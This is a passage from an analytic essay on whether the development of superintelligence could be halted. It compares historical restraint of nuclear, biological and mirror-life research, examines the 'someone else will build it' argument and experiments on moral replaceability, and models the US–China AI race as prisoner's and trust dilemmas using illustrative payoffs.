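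Most of the treaty's members have no known weapons programme, but a country that relied on it to restrain the Soviet Union would have been badly mistaken. The precedent is worrying for AI because military and civilian work looked alike from outside. Korzekwa sees a similar difficulty with data centres, since one training an AI model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Data centres are at least much larger than fermentation plants and use far more electricity.

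### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the true test of whether humanity can control technology, because no conventional weapon comes close to replacing them. Many countries have built and stockpiled them. But in 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today.

Maas finds that governments undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different country, 22 to 29 programmes stopped, or roughly three quarters. Of the countries that stopped, South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them.

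Several things limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and accepted international inspections. The United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes, while its protection gave them less need for a bomb. Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea signed, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

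All of this restrained the spread of nuclear weapons after they had been invented, in wartime projects that nobody was trying to stop by treaty. Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread. Innovation needs educated people, capital, the rule of law and a prospect of profit, which few places have together, while a country that copies has a working design to follow. If he is right, stopping the first superintelligence would be easier in this respect than stopping a tenth country from getting the bomb. But the nuclear powers could accept a treaty that let them keep their weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would require the leading countries to give up the technology themselves.

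Those countries have also passed up some weapons they could have pursued. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton device, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, another version of Maas's essay, adds that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radioactive "death dust" even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. They could do without it because they had ordinary nuclear weapons.

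### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make one, and published a 299-page technical report in support. Immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it. Several members of the group had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

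Nobody can make a mirror organism yet. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, says it is at least a decade away and calls for clear red lines well before then. Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimate 10 to 30 years. Research leading towards one has continued. Earlier in 2026, University of Minnesota researchers reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations, though it was not a mirror cell.

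Restraint so far depends on funding rules and scientists' promises. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, but it would not be binding. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. Laboratories with no federal funding are only strongly encouraged to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, stopping all dangerous work by American institutions would take new legislation. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents.

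People disagree about where the forbidden work begins. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body is slow to break them down, but the techniques for making them are also steps towards a mirror bacterium. At a discussion in Geneva, reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher preferred narrow red lines to global frameworks that try to anticipate every danger.

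The case against making mirror bacteria is the nearest parallel to the case against superintelligence. In both, experts in the field are warning about something that doesn't exist, using arguments they can't fully test without making it, and a single release could harm the whole world. But a mirror bacterium has almost no use, so nobody has had to give up much. The restraint is also only two years old, and it won't really be tested until someone is able to make one.

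### How the cases compare with AI

The table gives rough judgements about each technology when people were deciding whether to hold it back.

| Technology | Military value | Commercial value | Capable actors | Visibility of the work | Cost of entry | Danger clear beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Little at the time | Large, but years away | A small research community | Low | Low | No, only suspected |
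| Cloned or edited babies | Little | Small | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until a birth | Low | Yes, for the child |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for nuclear powers | None | Dozens of countries | Low | Moderate | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | None | A few dozen countries | Fairly high | Very high | Yes, after 1945 |
| Mirror life | Little | Almost none | None yet | Low | High, but likely to fall | Argued, not demonstrated |
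| Frontier AI | Very high | Very high | A handful, with others close behind | High for data centres, low for algorithms | Very high at the frontier | Disputed |

Only frontier AI combines very high military value with very high commercial value. Governments that gave up nuclear weapons did not have to overrule companies earning billions from them. Maas lists features that seem to have helped countries hold back without an agreement, such as long, uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He thinks these are absent or weaker for AI.

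AI's dependence on expensive hardware makes it easier to restrain. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. They had nothing similar to control in He Jiankui's case. But Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, because many actors could develop AI unsafely, a new government might withdraw from an agreement, and research on algorithms is hard to restrict in a way that others can check.

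The number of capable actors matters more when a single breach could be fatal. If each actor has a 5 percent chance of breaking a ban in any decade, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five actors breaks it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With thirty actors, it is about 79 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why restraint that works tolerably well for nuclear weapons might be inadequate for superintelligence. Korzekwa makes a similar point about nuclear power. Two plants are about twice as worrying as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the risk, but a single AI system might endanger everyone.

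### What sceptics get right

Barnett and colleagues' claim of inevitability does not cover technologies with good substitutes or slow benefits. They give three examples of restraint that failed. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press through licences and censorship, but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government. This effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

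In all three examples, a government was trying to contain something that people already had and could copy, so they are weaker evidence about whether governments can prevent an invention that still needs enormous data centres. Encryption is the most troubling precedent for AI because an algorithm or a trained model, like encryption software, can cross a border as a file.

The argument about substitutes fits most of the record. Nuclear powers could do without germ weapons, and countries under American protection could rely on that instead of their own bomb. Medicine is a partial exception. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The potential benefit was large, though again it would have gone mostly to the public rather than to a company or an army.

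In none of these cases did everyone capable of building a technology leave it alone even though it promised its first owner both immediate riches and decisive military power and had no substitute. Advocates of stopping superintelligence have to admit that doing so would be unprecedented. But the sceptics have less support than they suggest, because very few technologies have combined all these incentives, and people seldom made a serious joint attempt to stop those few before they were built.

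### From "never" to a probability

A single success refutes the claim that nobody ever restrains a useful technology, and there are several. Estimating how often restraint works also requires knowing how many times people tried it, and nobody has a list of all the attempts. Suppose that only a tenth of Maas's 160 candidates turn out to be deliberate restraint of something valuable, which would leave 16 successes. The success rate would be 50 percent if people had seriously tried to stop 32 such technologies, but 1 percent if they had tried to stop 1,600.

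The available lists are also biased in more than one direction. Researchers who look for restraint tend to find it, and may count a technology that people dropped because it didn't work. But Maas points out that people remember arms races and broken treaties more easily than weapons that nobody built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project was never feasible, when the people who abandoned it thought it was.

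Maas concludes that the record should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint, but he doesn't recommend restraint for AI. That seems about right. Someone who gave a treaty on superintelligence no chance because they thought such things never happen should raise their estimate. They can't work out from the record whether to raise it to 2 percent or to 20, because that depends on who would have to agree and what they stand to lose.

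## "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Few people will ever have a say in a treaty on superintelligence, but thousands decide each year whether to work for a company that is trying to build it. Some of them think it could be catastrophic and take the job anyway, because they believe that turning it down would only leave the work to someone else. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, describes the same reasoning inside the companies, with the addition that the someone else would be less responsible. The addition makes a different and better argument, which needs separate treatment. The plain version, the replacement argument, goes like this:

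1. If I abstain, someone else will do the work.
2. They will do it just as soon.
3. The result will be the same.
4. Only results matter in deciding what I should do.
5. So I have no reason to abstain.

The conclusion follows, but it supports building AI less than people tend to notice. An engineer whose departure would change nothing also changes nothing by staying. If she accepts the argument, she can't take credit for any diseases the system cures, since somebody else would have built it. Her only remaining reasons for doing the work are her salary and her interest in it.

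As with Bell and Gray's telephones, the argument applies only when someone drops out while others carry on, or when an agreement leaves capable outsiders free to continue. If every country able to build superintelligence stopped, nobody would be left to build it.

### Partial replacement

The first two premises require replacement to be complete and immediate, but people who use the argument often claim less. In a January 2026 passage quoted in Fast Company's *Stop calling it inevitable*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that other companies would build the technology "nearly as fast", which leaves room for a delay.

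Suppose a developer's work brings superintelligence six months closer. If the developer shut down, its rivals would hire many of its staff and buy the chips it no longer needed. If this made up for 80 percent of the lost work, someone else would still build superintelligence, but 6 × (1 − 0.8), or 1.2, months later than if the developer had carried on.

If each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, as assumed earlier for illustration, those 1.2 months lower it by a tenth of a point, which saves 8 million lives in expectation.

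The share that rivals make up depends partly on the labour market. When engineers leave an industry, employers offer higher pay, which attracts newcomers but also leads some employers to make do with fewer staff. If a small rise in pay attracts three newcomers for every post that employers give up, then three newcomers arrive for every four engineers who leave, and the replaced share is 75 percent. In general, the share is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the number of newcomers that the rise in pay attracts and *b* is the number of posts that employers give up because of it. Replacement is complete only if employers will pay any price, or if an unlimited number of equally good people would work at the current one.

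There may be enough ordinary programmers to replace those who refuse to build AI. Far fewer people can direct a frontier project, and companies would hardly compete so hard for individual researchers if they thought them interchangeable. But companies pay partly to keep researchers away from rivals, and that affects who builds the AI first more than when it is built.

One engineer's effect is far smaller than a company's, because replacement happens at two levels. Suppose the developer has 1,000 researchers and each is responsible for a thousandth of the six months, or about four and a half hours. One of them resigns, and her employer replaces her with someone who does 90 percent of what she did. Rivals make up 80 percent of the remaining loss, so her resignation delays superintelligence by about five minutes.

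At one percentage point a year, a five-minute delay still saves about 800 lives in expectation. That figure is a poor reason to resign, since the rate is invented. About 600 people also die from all causes in any five minutes, and a superintelligence that turned out well might have saved some of them. But replacement reduces the good and bad effects of a delay in the same proportion. So if delay is worthwhile on balance, her resignation still does some good at 98 percent replacement, though much less than it would without replacement.

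The engineer still gives up her whole salary, but she has only 2 percent of the effect she would have if nobody replaced her. This tradeoff is the most useful point in the replacement argument. An engineer who wants to reduce the danger and learns that employers can easily replace her has good reason to ask whether she could do more by campaigning, working on safety, or staying and giving money away.

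The five minutes is also only an average. Most resignations probably don't change the date at all, but an occasional one delays a project for weeks or persuades colleagues to leave too. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed side effects like these in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". They can also be harmful, since a resignation may remove the only person who would have objected to a dangerous decision.

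### Contributions too small to notice

People who call themselves replaceable often add that their part is too small to matter. Glover answered this by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, so each has plainly harmed somebody. The next week, some of the bandits have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one of the hundred baked beans in every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, although the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

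Glover concluded that harm of this kind is divided among the acts that cause it. If it takes a hundred such acts to produce a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), described a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they leave all the victims in agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts very wrongly, even if no victim could tell whether any one torturer had pressed the button.

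These cases are a good answer to an engineer who says her own code hardly matters because she is one of thousands, but they don't answer the replacement argument. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans between them, which is a whole lunch. But if another bandit also eats the share he left, the villagers gain nothing from his absence.

Parfit had a different case for that situation. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died without him. If that were a defence, neither would have done anything wrong, even though together they killed him. Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference on its own. To exclude innocent bystanders, he counted only the smallest group of people who would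 have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

The frontier AI companies could be in a similar position. If five companies can each build superintelligence without the others, the smallest group that could have prevented it is all five, and on Parfit's principle each of them takes part in causing it. This gives them a strong reason to stop together, but a company that is certain the rest will continue protects no one by stopping alone.

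### When someone else really would do it

A well-known case of this kind comes from Bernard Williams's essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that the work will go on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

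A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, has to tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and that even people who accept it should not find it obvious. In his view, each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions that we don't have for what other people do after we refuse. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments that make up his life. A theory that requires him to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome leaves no room for what Williams called integrity.

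A related reply appeals to complicity, but it concerns George's connection with the people the weapons might kill. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it, whatever difference their own part makes. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that almost no individual airman affected how much of the city burned. Similarly, under criminal law, a hired killer can't defend himself by pointing out that the client had a second killer in mind.

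Some people who have done serious wrong accept that being replaceable doesn't excuse them. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping hide Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), a study of how people behave when they can blame the rest of a group, quotes the remark.

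A consequentialist, someone who thinks that only results matter, has a good answer to both replies. The victims of a weapon are no better off because George kept out of it. If he could have slowed the research by joining it and he refused, he put his own moral record ahead of their lives. Glover made a similar complaint about Alexander Solzhenitsyn's principle that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. A consequentialist can also explain why people admire those who refuse, since employers find it harder to do terrible things when many people won't help. On this account, though, refusal is only a useful habit, and someone sure that her refusal would have no such influence would have no reason to refuse.

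However, the consequentialist's answer loses much of its force if someone else would fully replace the engineer. The outcome is then the same whether or not she takes part, so consequences give her no reason to join or to abstain. Even a small reason of another kind then decides the matter, unless her salary outweighs it. To conclude that she has no reason to abstain, a person must hold that integrity and complicity don't matter at all, and few people believe that about contract killing.

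If George's presence really would slow the weapons down, taking the job would have better results, and the replies have to outweigh that. Williams didn't think they always could. In the same essay, an army captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, and offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor named Jim will shoot one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept. So Williams's view gives an engineer little support for refusing to join an AI company if joining could greatly reduce the chance of human extinction.

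Complicity also presupposes that the collective project is wrong. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm, even with a large risk of catastrophe, will not see herself as one of the bandits. But most people who have reached a final stop believe the world would be safer if everyone stopped, so they have more difficulty dismissing the complicity argument. It gives them a reason to keep out of the work even if doing so won't change the outcome. It gives them much less reason to support a treaty, because a person can avoid taking part in something without trying to prevent it.

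### "Better us than someone careless"

In October 2016, members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, warned that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries", which he said would care much less about humanitarian law. The third premise of the replacement argument is that the result would be the same, but Johnson claimed it would be worse. Falk and colleagues consider this version more refined, though they suspect it is often only an excuse.

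The claim that someone less careful will build it is stronger than the plain version because it gives a person a moral reason to do the work, while the plain version at most removes a reason against it. It also needs more evidence, because it holds only if the speaker is more careful than the likely replacement, has some chance of ending up in control, and doesn't make the whole situation worse by joining in.

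Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a rival company builds the first superintelligence and 15 percent if "we" do. Entering the field gives us a 30 percent chance of leading it. The overall risk is then

0.30 × 15 + 0.70 × 20 = 18.5 percent,

which is 1.5 percentage points lower than if we stay out. But a new competitor may also speed up the race, because its rivals have one more company to worry about and less time to test their systems. If that adds two points, the total is 20.5 percent, and the world would have been safer without us.

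The careful company's greater safety helps only if it wins, while the haste its entry adds raises the risk whoever wins. If its winning would lower the risk by five points and the added haste raises it by two, the company needs more than a 40 percent chance of winning for its entry to reduce the risk overall. A company that accepts this argument should therefore be willing to leave the race if it falls far behind, although by then it may have done much of the damage by speeding the race up.

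A company can also reduce the risk without leading. If it publishes safety methods that its rivals adopt, the risk when a rival leads might fall from 20 percent to 19. The total risk is then 0.30 × 15 + 0.70 × 19 + 2, or 19.8 percent, slightly lower than if the company stays out. These numbers are invented, and they are so close that a one-point change reverses the answer. Anyone who applies the argument to a real company needs some estimate of how much its entry speeds up the others, which is the figure people most often leave out.

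The five-point advantage is also suspect, because people are poor judges of whether they are more responsible than their competitors. Suppose the haste caused by each new entry adds only one point of risk, so each newcomer expects to lower the total from 20 percent to 19.5. If five companies enter on this reasoning and none is really safer than the rest, the risk rises to 25 percent.

Something like this may have happened. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped to found OpenAI that year. Several senior staff left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, largely to put more emphasis on safety, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after criticising both Google and OpenAI. Each new company became one of the careless rivals that justified founding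 the next. This doesn't mean the three companies made things worse, since nobody knows how Google would have behaved without them.

### Experiments on the replacement excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can blame someone else. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech gave people in Germany a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were healthy but no longer needed by a laboratory, and each would live about two years if spared. Participants watched a video of mice being killed with gas before they decided.

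In the first condition, 124 people chose alone, and 46 percent of them accepted €10 to have a mouse killed. In the second, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Here 72 percent of sellers agreed to a price of €10 or less. *Markets Make Us Less Moral* (Draxler, 2013) reports that the figure was 76 percent in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers. When the researchers used coupons instead of mice, trading in a market made little difference.

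Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, but their traders also had more chances to choose. People who decided alone chose once, while pairs of traders bargained ten times, and the researchers counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any round. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the effects of trading and repetition in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), a Swiss study with 666 participants. People could take money in exchange for giving up a donation of 60 Swiss francs, rather than a mouse's life. The donation was enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the share who would give it up for 10 francs or less.

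| | Deciding outside a market | Trading in a market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds | 69.4% | 74.5% |

Repetition accounts for nearly all of the difference. Over ten rounds, many people took the money at least once but behaved better in other rounds. The two-person market was also not a good test of the replacement argument, because either trader could save the mouse by refusing to deal.

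Falk and colleagues designed a much closer test. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Everyone decided at the same time whether to take €10, and if even one person in a group took it, all eight mice died. A person who expected someone else to take the money could therefore conclude that refusing it would save no mice.

In these groups, 58.6 percent took the money, compared with 46.0 percent of the 124 people who decided alone about one mouse. Those 124 were probably the same people as in the 2013 experiment, since the number and the result are identical. The difference is moderate and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but at least one person in every group took the money, so every mouse died. People who thought their choice was unlikely to matter were much more willing to kill, though about 18 percent of those who were certain it would not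 matter refused the money.

The same researchers repeated the experiment with a children's cancer charity, to which each person could give €15 or keep €10. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups of eight. When the groups played again after learning that someone had destroyed their donation, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people who decided alone.

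Most participants in the groups overestimated their influence. With 58.3 percent of people taking the money, the chance that all seven of the others would refuse was 0.417⁷, or about 0.2 percent, far lower than most of them thought. Had they known the true odds, even more of them might have taken the money. The replacement argument was almost always factually correct in this experiment, and a group whose members all relied on it ended up with nothing for the charity.

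*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) brought the test closer to a real industry. Every trade in its market cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When each trader could make only one trade, 16 percent tried to trade for a tiny profit. When each could make three, 32 percent did. When any single trader could supply the entire market, so that nobody could prevent a trade by staying out, 83 percent did. The same thing happened in markets made up of people with similar moral views, so a few ruthless traders were not the explanation.

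Of 1,022 participants, 841 still rated taking €1 in place of a €1.50 donation as socially inappropriate. People disapproved of trading to about the same degree in all the markets, but they traded anyway where others could replace them.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, are more hopeful about such norms. In their experiments, another person could take a selfish option if the participant passed it up. The results are consistent with the possibility that a clear moral norm limits the use of the replacement excuse. The 2017 version of the paper put this more firmly, reporting that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to act selfishly where there was no norm. These findings are hard to reconcile with the vaccine market, where a norm existed and people broke it. Norms may influence people less while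 they are trading, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

Hearing the excuse may be enough to change what some people do. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,414 people in Germany to choose between cheaper products and cleaner ones, such as an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey. A random fifth of participants had one of their choices carried out as a payment to them or a donation to a climate charity. One group read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In preliminary results, this group chose the more polluting product more often, especially for travel and clothing.

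Another group read that the seat might stay empty and go to waste, and this had an even larger effect. The two statements imply opposite predictions about what other people will do, yet both made the flight more popular. This suggests that some participants wanted a reason to take the cheaper option and didn't much care which reason it was.

### From the laboratory to AI companies

Most of these participants were students deciding about small sums, while an AI company stands to gain or lose billions. Larger rewards could make the excuse more tempting. But the students' choices were anonymous, and the public knows which companies build frontier AI. The experiments are better evidence about individual engineers and managers, who also make private decisions inside a large group, than about boards of directors.

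Competition may also affect companies differently. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) analyses a theoretical model in which intense competition does not drive out the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences. The result depends on customers being able to tell which suppliers behave well. That condition is hard to meet for AI models, because people who buy access to one can rarely judge how carefully a company trained it.

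Under the experiments' rules, one selfish choice also destroyed everything, even if the other seven participants held back. A company that leaves AI development may instead delay it by weeks or months. There are also fewer companies than participants. If only two others could do the work, and each was as likely to refuse as to accept, there would be a 25 percent chance that both refused, compared with 0.2 percent in the groups of eight. So the experiments show how people behave when they can almost certainly blame someone else, but not whether an AI developer is in that position.

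People may also overestimate how replaceable they are after seeing what others in their industry do. After the market had closed, Ziegler and colleagues asked their traders to guess how much the typical participant cared about the donations. Traders in the markets with several trades per person guessed much too low. They had seen nearly everyone trade and took this as evidence that nearly everyone was selfish, although most of those people had traded because they expected others to. An engineer who sees every AI company pressing ahead could easily make the same mistake about the people at other companies.

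The students couldn't talk to each other or make agreements, but companies and governments can. One version of the charity experiment suggests what a little information can achieve. Falk and colleagues had 30 groups of eight decide one after another, and told each person what the earlier ones had done. Once somebody had taken the money, about 95 percent of those who followed took it too. As long as nobody had taken it, only about 32 percent did. Still, only two of the 30 groups kept their donation, because one person taking the money was enough to destroy it. If each person has a 68 percent chance of holding back, everyone in a group of eight will do so about 5 percent of the time, and everyone in a group of three about 31 percent of the time.

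## "We have no choice but to race"

If a company stops building AI, competitors may take over its work. Governments have a greater fear, that if they stop, another country will build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a crash programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025.

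Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the assumptions behind such plans before criticising them. Slightly simplified, the race argument is:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while others do not will be able to dominate them.
3. A rival's dominance would be disastrous for our security and freedom.
4. A rival is racing to build AGI, or soon will be.
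5. So we should race, and win.

Someone can accept all of this and also believe that AGI might kill everyone. They think losing the race would be worse, or that staying out of it wouldn't remove the danger.

The second premise assumes that the winner gains an advantage it can keep and control, though people seldom state this. Winning achieves little if the losers catch up within months, and no country has won if the system escapes its makers. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, denies that a winner would have control. He writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AGI will "absorb and seek power rather than grant it".

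### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that billions of automated scientists and engineers will produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost at least 20,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons. He argues that China could compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms.

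Aschenbrenner takes the danger of AI seriously, and he wants a long lead partly because of it. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure its systems were safe, but a two-month lead would leave no time for this.

He doubts that a treaty could provide the same safety. The arms-control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months of secret work on AI could bring dominance, cheating would be far more tempting. He would therefore offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. The United States would share the benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept safety rules.

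This is a plan for reducing the danger, but it depends on a long lead, which the United States doesn't have. Chinese models are only months behind, and by Aschenbrenner's own standard that leaves little or no room for caution.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also written that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that anxiety about China makes any lead feel too small, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent reason not to slow down.

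### Two games

People who say they have no choice but to race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. The table shows a country's payoffs, using Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's figures for the race argument. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each side does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help by itself, because each side gains by breaking it.

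A trust dilemma differs in one respect:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Racing is still the better reply to a rival who races. But if the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5 and racing only 3, so a side that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a race. Both sides prefer restraint, but fear that the other will race can be enough to start a race.

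Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence presents countries with a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion in steps. They first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing adds catastrophic risks. This leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, since a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because the winner might not be able to dominate its rivals. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could reduce the danger further. The trust dilemma appears only with this last change, which assumes that the countries would make good use of the time gained by not racing.

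### How much danger it takes

The amount of danger determines which game the countries are playing, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each country values catastrophe at 0, its rival's dominance at 40, mutual restraint at 80 and its own dominance at 100. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if both countries race, and *q* the probability if only one does. A country racing alone has less reason to hurry, so *q* is lower than *p*. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth an average of 70.

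| Outcome for a country | Formula | *p* = 20%, *q* = 10% | *p* = 30%, *q* = 25% | *p* = 60%, *q* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| It races, rival holds back | 100(1 − *q*) | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Both race | 70(1 − *p*) | 56 | 49 | 28 |
| It holds back, rival races | 40(1 − *q*) | 36 | 30 | 30 |
| Kind of game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Holding back is always best |

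At the lowest risks, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. With *p* at 30 percent and *q* at 25, it should race only if it expects its rival to race. When a mutual race carries a 60 percent risk, the country does better to let its rival race alone, with a payoff of 30 rather than 28. The rival may then dominate it, but catastrophe would be much more likely if both raced.

So a person who thinks that racing would probably kill everyone can't simply add that we have no choice. With these values, cheating on a rival who holds back is no longer worthwhile once *q* exceeds 20 percent. If *q* is 25 percent, joining a rival who races is no longer worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 57 percent. Below those levels, the race argument can be rational for someone who accepts that AI is dangerous.

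In a fourth combination, *p* is 60 percent but *q* is only 10. A country then does best by racing if its rival holds back (90 versus 80) and by holding back if its rival races (36 versus 28). Game theorists call this chicken. Each country gains by convincing the other that it will never stop, which is a reason to be wary of leaders who announce that the race is unstoppable.

The result also depends on how bad losing the race would be. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction will build its own. In the illustration, if a rival's dominance has a value of 0, then holding back while the rival races has an expected value of 0, and racing has an expected value of 50(1 − *p*). Racing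 is then the rational response to a racing rival at any risk short of certainty.

Few people think that living under a foreign power is as bad as the death of everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the risk that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere.

Even in a trust dilemma, a country may need to be very confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose the risk is 30 percent if both countries race (*p*) and 25 percent if only one does, and let *r* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back has an expected value of 80*r* + 30(1 − *r*), and racing has an expected value of 75*r* + 49(1 − *r*), so holding back is better only if *r* is above about 79 percent. If *p* were 55 percent, *r* would only have to be above about 23 percent.

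Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they think a race would be far worse than mutual restraint. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back against a racer 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees even a 12 percent chance that its rival will too. They conclude that monitoring could be far from perfect and still be enough. That follows from their numbers, but when the danger is more moderate, a trust dilemma can be almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

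### Why racers cut corners

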